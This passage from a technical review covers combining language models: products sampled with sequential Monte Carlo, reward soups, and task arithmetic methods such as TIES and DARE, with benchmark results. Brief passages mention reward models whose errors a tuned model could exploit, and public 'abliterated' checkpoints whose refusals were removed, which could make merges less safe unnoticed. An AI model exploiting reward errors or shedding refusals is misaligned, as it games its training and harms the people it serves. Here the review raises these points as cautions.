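The paper reports MMLU as the exception to its gains; no combination beat the better prompt on that test with any model. But Qwen also scored more than seven points below its better prompt on GSM8K, where its other prompt scored only 66.8. Phi gained a lot on GSM8K, but both of its original prompts evidently suited it badly. Gains came mostly on questions that both prompts answered correctly some of the time. Searching for agreement adds little when one prompt already succeeds or both fail.

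On database queries with Llama, the average scored 39.3 and the better prompt 36.9, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. An exact average cannot score higher than its best component. The most likely explanation is that ten drafts were too few to sample accurately from the target.

For Phi on word sorting, all of the gain over the better prompt came from sampling whole texts. The token-level product scored 26.2, the same as that prompt, and sequential Monte Carlo raised this to 28.5. In tests with the minimum, switching off resampling changed accuracy by less than a point, so with ten drafts nearly all the correction came from the weights. A developer could apparently generate ten complete texts independently, pick one by weight and do about as well.

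Chan and colleagues used an estimate of the normalising constant to judge how close each run came to its target. Closer runs were usually more accurate for the minimum and the product, but the correlations between closeness and accuracy were weak and mostly negative for the average and the maximum. Accuracy under the minimum and the product tended to rise over the first few drafts and was flat beyond about ten.

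The extra drafts take time. On the JSON task, Llama alone needed 0.33 seconds per question, the token-level product 1.93, ten drafts 4.62 and 75 drafts 19.54. The token-level product took nearly six times as long as Llama alone with only two forward passes per token, so better code could probably reduce every time except Llama's own. For two models with different vocabularies, which have to be converted to bytes, ten drafts took between 76 and 155 seconds.

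### Estimating what comes next

Sequential Monte Carlo finds a bad beginning only once the disagreement shows up, and by then it may have discarded better drafts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this with twist functions, learned estimates of how well an unfinished text will turn out. Their target is a base model $p_0$ multiplied by a score $\phi$ for the complete text, and the ideal twist for a partial text $y_{\le t}$ is the expected score over the base model's continuations:

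$$\psi_t^*(y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \sum_{y_{>t}} p_0(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\, \phi(y)$$

If $\phi$ is the exponentiated reward $e^{R/\beta}$, this target is the perfectly tuned model from the start of the report. In the X/Y example, the corresponding estimates would be 0.0198 for X and 1 for Y. They would be available before the second token, so the sampler would choose X about 2% of the time from the outset.

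The training method raises the twist on beginnings taken from good complete texts and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours. A poor twist wastes drafts but leaves the target unchanged, because the last weight always uses the true score. Zhao and colleagues used the method to generate undesirable outputs for safety testing, write reviews with a chosen sentiment, and fill gaps in text. The drawback for a composite is that someone must train the twist, and perhaps retrain it for each new set of coefficients.

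Related work on output formats gives an idea of the benefit. Systems that force a model to write valid JSON usually block invalid tokens at each step and renormalise, which distorts the distribution in the same way as a token-level product. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model trained to imitate the large one, to estimate which partial outputs are likely to lead to valid ones. In a function-calling test with Llama 3.1 8B, four drafts with this guidance reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for sixteen drafts without it. But guidance from the largest hidden Markov model made generating each token about ten times slower, while blocking tokens alone added only 8% to generation time, so using fewer drafts may not be faster.

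### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

The experiments described so far with products of language models measure accuracy, and they combine prompts or general-purpose models instead of components tuned for separate goals. Kurennoy and colleagues come closer to the alignment case. They used DPO to tune two pairs of adapters for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. One pair favoured helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, and the other favoured accuracy and brevity on GSM8K.

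Their sampler, independence Metropolis–Hastings, works only with complete responses. It draws $M$ responses from the token-level product and records for each one $\rho$, the product of the sums $z_t$. Starting from the first response, it moves to the next if that has a higher $\rho$, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the next response's $\rho$ divided by the current one's. In the X/Y example, one extra response cuts the share of texts beginning with X from 50% to about 25%, and nine extra responses cut it to 2%. The paper proves that, for any number of responses, this method brings the output at least as close to the whole-text product as picking one response with probability proportional to $\rho$. On the real tasks, the two methods performed almost identically.

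On GSM8K, sampling 17 responses per question raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over the token-level product and shortened the answers by 16 to 42 tokens. Sampling three responses gave most of the accuracy gain and added 16% to 20% to the waiting time when they were generated in parallel. A majority vote over the same 17 responses was another 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate, but its answers were longer.

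The dialogue results were less favourable. At each of three balances, moving closer to the whole-text product made responses more harmless but less helpful, according to two small reward models. Despite the extra computation, the weighted score fell when helpfulness had a weight of 0.5 or 0.75, and showed no clear change at 0.25. This is consistent with the theory, because even with perfectly tuned components, the whole-text product maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and the raw reward can rise or fall. The balance between the two goals also changed while the coefficients stayed the same, so results from a composite tested with one sampler may not hold for the same composite with another.

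Earlier evidence suggests that normalising over whole texts can make the writing worse. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the common practice of sampling only from a model's most likely tokens, which also renormalises at each step. They proved that the resulting distortion can grow in proportion to the length of the text. But when they removed the distortion, text from Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters resembled human writing less in most settings, and was shorter and more repetitive. Products may have a similar bias towards short texts. When the weights add up to 1, every step at which the models disagree multiplies a draft's weight by a number below 1, and a long response has more such steps.

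Selecting whole responses by reward is a more direct way to pursue alignment goals. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a small calibration set to choose how heavily to penalise expected harm, then subtracts that penalty from the helpfulness reward. The penalty is exactly justified for scoring complete responses, but is only a heuristic for steering individual tokens. Generating several complete responses and keeping the one with the highest score gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and came close to direct tuning.

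## Averaging weights tuned on different rewards

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tuned a copy of the same model on each reward, then averaged the copies' weights. The result, a reward soup, runs only one network for every token, while the methods described so far run several.

### The procedure

1. The developer picks one starting model, usually one that already follows instructions.
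2. Reinforcement learning tunes a separate copy on each reward $R_i$, with all other settings the same. This gives the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$.
3. The developer picks a range of candidate mixes. Each has coefficients $\lambda_i$ that are at least 0 and sum to 1, and its weights are $\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$.
4. Each candidate responds to a set of validation prompts, and the developer keeps the one that scores highest on the user's own reward.

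Retraining mixes the rewards before training, while a soup mixes the weights afterwards, so the user's priorities can stay open until the last step.

### Two working hypotheses

Rame and colleagues state two hypotheses on which the method depends. They call them working hypotheses because no theorem guarantees them for real networks. Write $R_k(\theta)$ for the average reward $k$ that a network with weights $\theta$ earns. The first hypothesis is that for every reward and every mix,

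$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If two models score 0 and 10 on some reward, the model made by averaging their weights equally must score at least 5. On a plot of two rewards, the averaged models then lie on or above the straight line between the two original models.

This adapts an idea from supervised learning called linear mode connectivity. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines it through the loss barrier, the most by which the loss along the straight path between two networks exceeds a straight line between their own losses:

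$$\max_{\lambda}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - \lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Two networks with similar losses are linearly connected if the loss barrier along the straight path between their weights is close to zero. Averaging only reaches points on this straight path, so a curved path of low loss is not enough. The midpoint of the straight path often has a very high loss (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026).

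The second hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto front. For every Pareto-optimal network $\theta^*$, some mix earns the same rewards:

$$\exists\,\lambda:\quad R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) = R_k(\theta^*) \quad \text{for all } k$$

This much stronger claim would mean that, for any weighted sum of the rewards, some mix is optimal. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a real model, so Rame and colleagues compared their soups with models retrained on weighted sums of the rewards.

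### Why a common start helps

As described earlier, a common starting model keeps the components' features aligned and their weights close together. Closeness makes averaging weights similar to averaging outputs. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the logits for input $x$. Near the averaged weights $\theta_\lambda$, each component's output is approximately

$$f(x,\theta_i) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) + \nabla f(x,\theta_\lambda)\cdot(\theta_i - \theta_\lambda)$$

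Now multiply by $\lambda_i$ and add over the components. The differences $\theta_i - \theta_\lambda$ cancel, because $\theta_\lambda$ is their average, which leaves

$$\sum_i \lambda_i f(x,\theta_i) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda)$$

The left side is the sum that MOD computes at each token. For close components, a reward soup therefore approximates mixing logits with less compute, and its error grows with the square of the distance between the components. When Rame and colleagues compared the two on image captioning, averaging predictions worked better but took twice as much compute to run.

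When the weights are close enough together, a smooth reward is also approximately quadratic, with its peak at the weights of the component tuned on it. Such a function curves downwards everywhere, so its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points, which is the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis also requires the rewards to curve in similar ways.

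How far training can go before averaging stops working is an empirical question. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions, and the averaged models still worked well. Fine-tuned models share a long training history and differ only in the last stage, which *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives as a reason for optimism, though it adds that this does not guarantee that any two of them will merge safely.

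The training method may also matter. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) averaged adapters trained for reasoning with different methods and measured the loss on the correct answers to GSM8K problems. Some pairs showed no barrier. The loss between a DPO adapter and one trained with another method, RIFT, rose from 3.82 to 8.64 in the half of the path nearer to DPO, which the paper describes as a sharp barrier. However, the measure is a poor fit for DPO because it scores the bare answer immediately after the question, while the DPO model normally works through a long solution first.

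### Results on LLaMA-7B

For text, Rame and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model. They trained adapters using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. On both summary tasks, they also retrained the model with several weightings of the two rewards.

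The soups lay above the straight line between the components, which supports the first hypothesis. They also passed through the point reached by retraining on the equal average of the rewards, which supports the second. The hypervolumes in the table measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower values are better, unlike for the hypervolumes given earlier.

| Task | Reward soup | Retraining for each mix |
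|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soup was about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit, with only two training runs for each task. Rame and colleagues suggest that soups sometimes beat retraining because averaging also smooths out random variation between runs. The conditions were easy in one respect, because responses during training were only 16 to 32 tokens long.

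In the four-reward test, they tuned four copies of an assistant on four reward models, then averaged the copies' weights with a coefficient of one quarter each. They report the result as a chart, in which the averaged model balanced all four rewards. This shows that four networks can be averaged without collapse, but it is weak evidence about conflicting aims, because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training.

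Averaging worked less well when the rewards conflicted more strongly. Rame and colleagues found that the soup beat retraining for an image generator with two reward models for visual appeal, but retraining did better when they added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images. The third reward conflicted with the other two because the safety detector flagged low-quality images less often. A developer who wants to balance helpfulness against harmlessness may face a similar conflict.

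One proposal is to train a model on all the rewards together first, then specialise copies of it and average those. In a related experiment on image captions, adding a third network trained on an equal balance of the rewards to the soup improved the front. The original soup had therefore not reached the Pareto front, so the second hypothesis was only approximately true there.

### When the best mix differs from the preference

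A user who values two rewards equally may need a very unequal mix. Take a network with a single weight $\theta$ and the rewards

$$R_1 = -\theta^2, \qquad R_2 = -9(\theta-1)^2$$

Tuning on the first reward gives $\theta = 0$, and tuning on the second gives $\theta = 1$. The sum of the rewards is highest where $-2\theta - 18(\theta - 1) = 0$, which is at $\theta = 0.9$, so the second component needs a coefficient of 0.9. Equal averaging gives $\theta = 0.5$, where the mean of the two rewards is −1.25, compared with −0.45 at $\theta = 0.9$.

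This happens because the second reward falls nine times as fast around its peak as the first. The best coefficients are proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the user's preference for reward $i$ and $\eta_i$ is how sharply that reward curves. Equal averaging would therefore suit someone who cares nine times as much about the first reward as the second. The components' weights don't reflect this difference in curvature, because the second reward peaks at $\theta = 1$ with or without the factor of 9, so the procedure tests candidate mixes on validation prompts.

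Evidence is mixed on how well it works to set the coefficients equal to the preferences. Rame and colleagues found this close to optimal on image captions. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary Soups* that it lost up to 24.7% of the attainable score on a summary task with Llama 2 7B.

Validation can find the best soup, but the best soup may still be a poor compromise. Add a second weight, $\phi$, for which the two curvatures are swapped:

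$$R_1 = -\theta^2 - 9\phi^2, \qquad R_2 = -9(\theta-1)^2 - (\phi-1)^2$$

| Network | θ | φ | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Component 2 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Best soup for equal preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Best network for equal preference | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The soup scores −2.5 on each reward, which is better than the components' average of −5, so the first hypothesis holds. The second fails because another network beats the soup on both rewards. A soup applies the same coefficient to all of a component's weights, so it cannot take $\theta$ mostly from one component and $\phi$ mostly from the other.

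Rame and colleagues bound this loss for quadratic rewards in which each weight contributes separately. Suppose the curvatures of the two rewards differ by at most a factor $M$ for any weight, and that switching to the other component costs $\Delta$ on either reward. For equal preference, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{(M-1)^2}{4(M+1)^2}\,\Delta$$

In the example, $M = 9$ and $\Delta = 10$, so the bound is 1.6, exactly the gap between −0.9 and −2.5. The loss is at most 2.8% of $\Delta$ when $M = 2$, and it stays below 25% of $\Delta$ for any $M$.

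### The theorem against weight averaging

These examples have no KL penalty. Shi and colleagues prove that weight averaging can also miss the optimum under the usual KL penalty, even when every component is perfectly tuned. They construct a small network for which no average of the components is optimal.

The network chooses among three responses, and the base model gives each a probability of one third. Reward $i$ is 1 for response $i$ and 0 for the others, and $\beta = 1$. The network multiplies two layers of weights to produce its logits. Component $i$ has a 1 in position $i$ of both layers and zeros elsewhere, so it gives response $i$ a logit of 1 and the others a logit of 0, which is optimal for reward $i$.

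Averaging puts $\lambda_i$ in position $i$ of both layers, and multiplying the layers gives the logits $(\lambda_1^2, \lambda_2^2, \lambda_3^2)$. Suppose the user's preferences are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are then $(t,\, t + \tfrac13,\, t + \tfrac23)$, where $t$ can be any constant because softmax cancels it. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits, which sum to at least 1.39. But the coefficients must sum to 1, so no average gives the optimal logits.

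Shi and colleagues do not report how far averaging falls short of the optimum, but the gap is easy to calculate for this network. The optimal model improves on the base by 0.037, measured as reward minus KL penalty. Averaging with coefficients equal to the preferences gives logits of 0, 0.11 and 0.44 and an improvement of 0.032, or 87% of the optimal model's improvement. Most of the shortfall arises because the shifts are too small. With coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to 1.39, the merged network would be exactly optimal.

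*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports similar shrinkage in very wide networks. It finds that each layer's output in a merged network is an exponentially weighted sum of the original networks' outputs at that layer. After the logits are suitably rescaled, the merged network matches a combination of the originals' outputs, even though the originals were trained independently.

The theorem shows that weight averaging has no general guarantee, but not that it works badly in practice. If training changes only a final linear layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the logits, so a reward soup is the same as MOD. Shi and colleagues also found that the two methods performed about equally well with T5-Large models tuned for relevance and factual accuracy. The soup fell clearly behind only after they applied the sign reversal described earlier to one component's attention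 layers.

### Averaged reward models and policies

Rame and other researchers at Google DeepMind later applied averaging to other parts of the training process. *WARM* (2024) averages the weights of several reward models trained on human preferences, aiming for a single reward model whose errors are harder for a language model to exploit. *WARP* (2024) averages policies, the reinforcement-learning term for the tuned models. It trains several from the same starting weights, merges them and then moves the result partway back towards those weights. It aims to get more reward for a given drift from the start, whereas a reward soup trades one reward against another.

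*WARP* merges with spherical interpolation, which avoids some of the shrinkage. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two components' changes from the starting weights and $\Omega$ the angle between them. The merged change is

$$\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,d_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,d_2$$

If the two changes have equal length and are at right angles, their plain average is 71% as long as either one. Spherical interpolation at $\lambda = 0.5$ gives each a coefficient of 0.71 and keeps the full length. These coefficients sum to 1.41, close to the 1.39 that the network in the theorem needed.

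Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, tested both kinds of averaging on a 12-billion-parameter Polish model. They tuned it on one preference dataset with three methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, so the components differed in training objective rather than reward data. A judge model compared responses to 181 prompts with answers written by people. The score is the percentage of responses judged at least as good as the human answer. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each equal mix's score and the average score of its two components.

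| Mix | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Average of seven measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO, plain | −1.5 | −11.4 | −19.8 | −5.7 |
| ORPO and KTO, plain | −0.6 | −1.7 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| DPO and KTO, plain | −0.4 | −6.3 | −22.2 | −4.8 |
| ORPO and DPO, spherical | +0.5 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +1.4 |
| ORPO and KTO, spherical | −0.5 | −3.1 | +12.6 | +1.6 |
| DPO and KTO, spherical | +0.2 | +8.5 | −11.7 | −0.8 |

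Motyka and colleagues conclude that plain averaging often moves scores almost in a straight line from one component's to the other's, with no significant loss of safety. But two of the three plain mixes fell about 20 points below that line on proactivity, which contradicts the first hypothesis for that quality. Spherical interpolation did better on average for all three pairs, but it produced working models only when the researchers used plain averaging for the normalisation layers, which keep the size of the network's intermediate values steady.

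*Personalized Soups* (2023), by Jang, Kim and colleagues, tunes models on different preferences and averages their weights to suit each user. Rame and colleagues warn that such personalisation could reinforce people's biases, and suggest that using carefully inspected components could limit how far it goes. That safeguard would depend on mixes staying within the range of their components' behaviour.

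### Recent comparisons

MOD's 12.8% advantage over reward soups did not hold in every later test. Kong and colleagues found that the two methods produced much the same tradeoff curve on a task that balanced helpfulness against safety, and that reward soups were the strongest existing adjustable method overall.

Kong and colleagues' own method, Evolutionary Soups, replaces the single fixed set of coefficients with a small network that computes each layer's coefficients from its intermediate values, so the mix can vary with the prompt and the depth. They evolved a population of these networks, keeping the ones that extended the Pareto front most. The method gave the best results among the adjustable methods on all three of their tasks, while a version with one set of coefficients for all layers did much worse. But the full method has to keep every adapter loaded, so it loses the soup's main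 advantage, a single merged network. On the assistant task, it still did worse than retraining.

Reward soups appeared to make a model worse in the *Swiss-Knife* test mentioned earlier. Karmakar and colleagues tuned three adapters for Qwen2.5-7B. The soup averaged 0.708 on their combined score for quality, safety and honesty, compared with 0.750 for the base model.

| Coefficients (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness) | Score |
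|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.688 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.720 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.543 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.714 |
| ½, 0, ½ | 0.760 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 0.732 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.763 |

The first three rows are single adapters with no averaging, and their mean is 0.650. The four mixes average 0.742, close to the base model, which scored between 0.737 and 0.767 across runs. The collapse to 0.543 occurred with the harmlessness adapter alone, although Karmakar and colleagues cite it as evidence that averaging does not protect against one objective taking over.

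The mixes may have scored better only because they were closer to the base model. An equal mix applies each of the three adapters at a third of its strength, which would soften the effects of bad tuning even if the adapters had nothing useful to combine. Averaging each adapter separately with the base model would test this explanation. Rame and colleagues tried this on image captioning and recovered only a small part of the Pareto front they got by averaging the tuned models together, so in that case combining the models did more than weaken the tuning.

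## Adding and subtracting the weight changes of fine-tuning

Task arithmetic takes the change in weights from the base model to each fine-tuned model, and adds it at any strength or subtracts it. Unlike the coefficients of a reward soup, its coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1. Researchers have added these changes to combine skills and to restore safety that later tuning had weakened, and have subtracted them to make models less toxic.

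### Addition, subtraction and analogy

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, with one entry for every weight in the network. A composite built from task vectors has the weights

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The method dates from 2022 and has three operations. Addition uses positive coefficients to give one network the skills of several components. For subtraction, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model to do something unwanted, such as writing insults, and gives its task vector a negative coefficient. Analogy estimates the task vector for a task without its own training data.

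Suppose a developer wants to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for product reviews. The developer can tune one copy of the base on the labelled product reviews, a second on the plain text of product reviews and a third on the plain text of restaurant reviews. The estimate is then

$$\tau_{\text{restaurant, labels}} \approx \tau_{\text{product, labels}} - \tau_{\text{product, text}} + \tau_{\text{restaurant, text}}$$

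This arithmetic is exact if every task vector is the sum of one part for the subject and one part for the skill, because the unwanted parts then cancel. The result lacks anything specific to the combination of subject and skill. For example, "cold" is a complaint about soup but not about a refrigerator, and none of the three copies was trained on labels that show this.

In the first experiments, adding vectors improved several tasks at once, and analogies improved performance on tasks without using their data. A common early test merged eight image classifiers tuned from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies of 48.1% for the base model, 90.5% for the eight separate classifiers, 66.0% for a plain weight average and 69.0% for task arithmetic. Task arithmetic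 therefore kept about half of the improvement from tuning in a single network.

Adding and subtracting the same task vector do not shift a real network's output by equal and opposite amounts. The earlier network with two weights outputs $a \cdot b \cdot x$, with $a = b = 1$ in the base. If tuning raises both weights to 2, the output rises from $x$ to $4x$. Subtracting the task vector from the base sets both weights to 0, and the output falls only from $x$ to 0. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) compared ordinary CLIP models with linear approximations of them, in which the two shifts would be equal and opposite. The linear versions had lower accuracy after addition but did better at subtraction.

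All the vectors in a sum must come from the same base model, for the reasons given earlier. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid this requirement for models that match images with text. They record how tuning changes the similarity between a set of images and a set of descriptions, then solve for an edit to another model's last layer that has the same effect. When they added two tasks from two other models, the target model gained 74% to 80% as much as it did from its own records. Subtracting a task cut accuracy on that task by 35.2 percentage points and on a control task by 4.5 points. They also tested audio models, but no language models.

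### Trimming, dropping and rescaling

Adding task vectors often works less well than the separate components, partly because two components may change the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, address this in three steps:

1. In each task vector, they keep the largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, they add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
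3. They average only the changes with that sign, leaving out the zeros.

They then multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the base. Here is how the last two steps treat two weights, in arbitrary units:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | +3 | −2 | 0 (trimmed) | +0.33 | +3 |
| Second weight | +3 | −2 | −2 | −0.33 | −2 |

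TIES keeps component 1's full change to the first weight, while plain averaging nearly erases it. Component 1 made the largest of the three changes to the second weight, but TIES moves that weight in the opposite direction.

TIES relies on the assumptions that small weight changes do not matter and that each weight can move in one direction for all the merged models. The first is well supported, because keeping only the largest 20% of changes barely affected the average score over eleven tasks. The second is less certain. Yadav and colleagues found opposite signs even between models tuned on the same task, so a difference in sign does not always mean that two tasks need different weight changes.

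They tested the method on several kinds of model, including two sizes of T5, an older Google language model. In the table, "validated" means they chose the settings on held-out data, and "fixed" means they used standard settings.

| Method | T5-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 |
| Task arithmetic, validated | 73.2 | 73.3 |
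| TIES, validated | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| Task arithmetic, fixed | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| TIES, fixed | 69.7 | 74.4 |

TIES was the best merging method in three of these four comparisons, but on T5-Base with fixed settings it did worse than task arithmetic. Even the best merges scored about 10 points below a model trained on all the tasks together.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which removes changes at random instead of by size. DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size.

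Consider a single unit in a layer, with inputs $x_j$ and weight changes $\Delta w_j$. Tuning shifts its output by $\sum_j \Delta w_j x_j$. Each term survives with probability $1-p$ and then counts $1/(1-p)$ times as much, so the average shift stays the same. The random error around that average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (\Delta w_j x_j)^2}$$

If 4,096 inputs contribute equally and in the same direction, dropping 90% of the changes gives an error of about 5% of the shift. With 256 inputs, the error is about 19%. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more dropping, up to 99% of changes in a 70-billion-parameter model. The error is also proportional to the size of the changes. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002. Long further pretraining changed them by around 0.03, and DARE failed in that case.

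The same calculation gives reason to doubt that DARE improves merging. Yu and colleagues expected sparser vectors to overlap less often, and they do, but DARE also enlarges each surviving change, so the merged weights are on average exactly those of plain task arithmetic. In a linear layer, DARE therefore adds noise without reducing interference on average, and any real benefit has to come from nonlinear effects or from a further step such as choosing signs.

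Yu and colleagues report that a merge of a general assistant and a mathematics model scored 3.18% higher than the mathematics model on GSM8K. A merge of the assistant and a code model scored 19.57% higher than the code model on MBPP, a programming benchmark. They also found that simply averaging such models gave satisfactory results.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that DARE does not need to drop changes at random. For small edits, the effect on the loss is roughly the sum of each weight's edit times the loss's slope for that weight. An edit is safe if it keeps this sum near zero, and random dropping is only one way to do that.

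### Learned coefficients and separate directions

Other repairs keep all the changes but scale them differently. AdaMerging learns coefficients that make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled examples more confident, assuming that confident predictions tend to be right. In the test on eight image tasks, Damirchi and colleagues list 70.1% for AdaMerging with one coefficient per component, only slightly above the 69.0% for plain task arithmetic. With a separate coefficient for each layer, it reached 80.1%, so most of the improvement evidently came from letting the balance vary by layer.

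Subspace methods use the singular value decomposition to split each layer's matrix of changes into directions, each with a size, and work with these instead of single weights. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes three of them. For a merge of $T$ components, TSV-Merge keeps the largest $1/T$ of each component's directions, makes the kept directions perpendicular across components and rebuilds a single matrix. Iso-C adds the task vectors first and then gives every direction in the sum the same size. Subspace Boosting enlarges only the weaker directions. All three rely on each component's skill lying in a few coherent directions, which is plausible for a model tuned on one clear task.

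### Merging arbitrary public checkpoints

Most tests of these repairs merged components that the researchers had trained for distinct tasks, but developers are more likely to download whatever tuned models (checkpoints) they can find. Hitit and colleagues took 12 public checkpoints tuned from each of four open models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They merged random subsets and measured average accuracy on 16 standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in accuracy from the base model in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The share of merges that beat the base is in brackets.

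| Method | 2 components | 4 components | 12 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.50 (88%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.14 (85%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.06 (77%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −2.55 (58%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −1.75 (22%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.23 (30%) | −5.36 (0%) |

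Model Stock averages the components and then moves the result back towards the base model, moving it further when the components agree less. The 12-component column is based on only one merge per model.

The oldest method did best overall, and two of the newest made results worse. TSV-Merge is the same method as TSVM, which beat the best data mixture in the earlier test by Yang and colleagues. Good results on carefully prepared components are evidently weak evidence of how a method will do on a random collection.

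A gain of one point is small, but only a quarter of the individual checkpoints beat their base. Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beat the best single checkpoint, by 0.8 to 1.7 points for three of the four models when merging all 12. That comparison is unreliable because, by the study's figures, 9 of the 12 checkpoints for Qwen3 4B scored higher than the one listed as best. Three of them also beat the base. The full merge was only 0.88 points above the base, so its lead over the true best checkpoint, if it has one, must be smaller than that. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging never matched the listed best checkpoint.

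The winning version of task arithmetic also changed the base model less than adding the task vectors would have, because the software divided their sum by the number of components. With 12 components, each counted for one twelfth. The vectors were nearly perpendicular. The average of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as each of them, while their sum is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long. For 12 components, these factors are 0.29 and 3.5. The averaged merge was therefore closer to the base than a typical component was.

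Merged models farther from the base model tended to be less accurate. Task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock generally moved the weights by less than 50 units in straight-line distance, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved them by 100 to 300 and sometimes more. These methods also move the weights in different directions, so this comparison alone cannot show that distance lowered accuracy. A better test changes only the length of the move, not its direction. When Hitit and colleagues stopped dividing by the number of components, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the coefficient. With the division, accuracy stayed flat for coefficients from 0.1 to 1.9 and dropped only at much higher values, such as 10.

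In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematics checkpoints. For Qwen3 8B, the merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three checkpoints. They conclude that components with distinct roles hardly interfere. However, averaging keeps both merges close to the base model, which alone could make their scores similar.

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether the merged models refused harmful requests, even though the pool for every base model included at least one "abliterated" checkpoint, whose makers had removed its refusals. A merge could therefore gain a point of accuracy and become less safe without these results showing it.

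### Merging in released models

Companies now also use merging to build their models. Cohere used it for Command A, a language model for business customers released in 2025. According to Hitit and colleagues' summary of the company's report, *Command A* (2025), the merged model kept much of the separate checkpoints' performance in their own fields but did not surpass them. This can still be a good result for a company, because customers need to run only one network. IBM used merging at an earlier stage for its Granite embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. It merged models trained for different objectives into a teacher, then trained the final model to imitate that teacher.

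Merged models can also do well on public leaderboards. Yu and colleagues used DARE to build a 7-billion-parameter model that ranked first in its size class on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Such leaderboards rank models by average benchmark score, which developers usually also optimise when they choose merging coefficients.

### Subtracting toxicity

To make a model less toxic by subtraction, a developer fine-tunes a copy on toxic text, computes its task vector and subtracts it from the base model's weights. But the copy also learns the format, vocabulary and grammar of the toxic examples, so subtracting the whole vector damages the model's ability to use these too.

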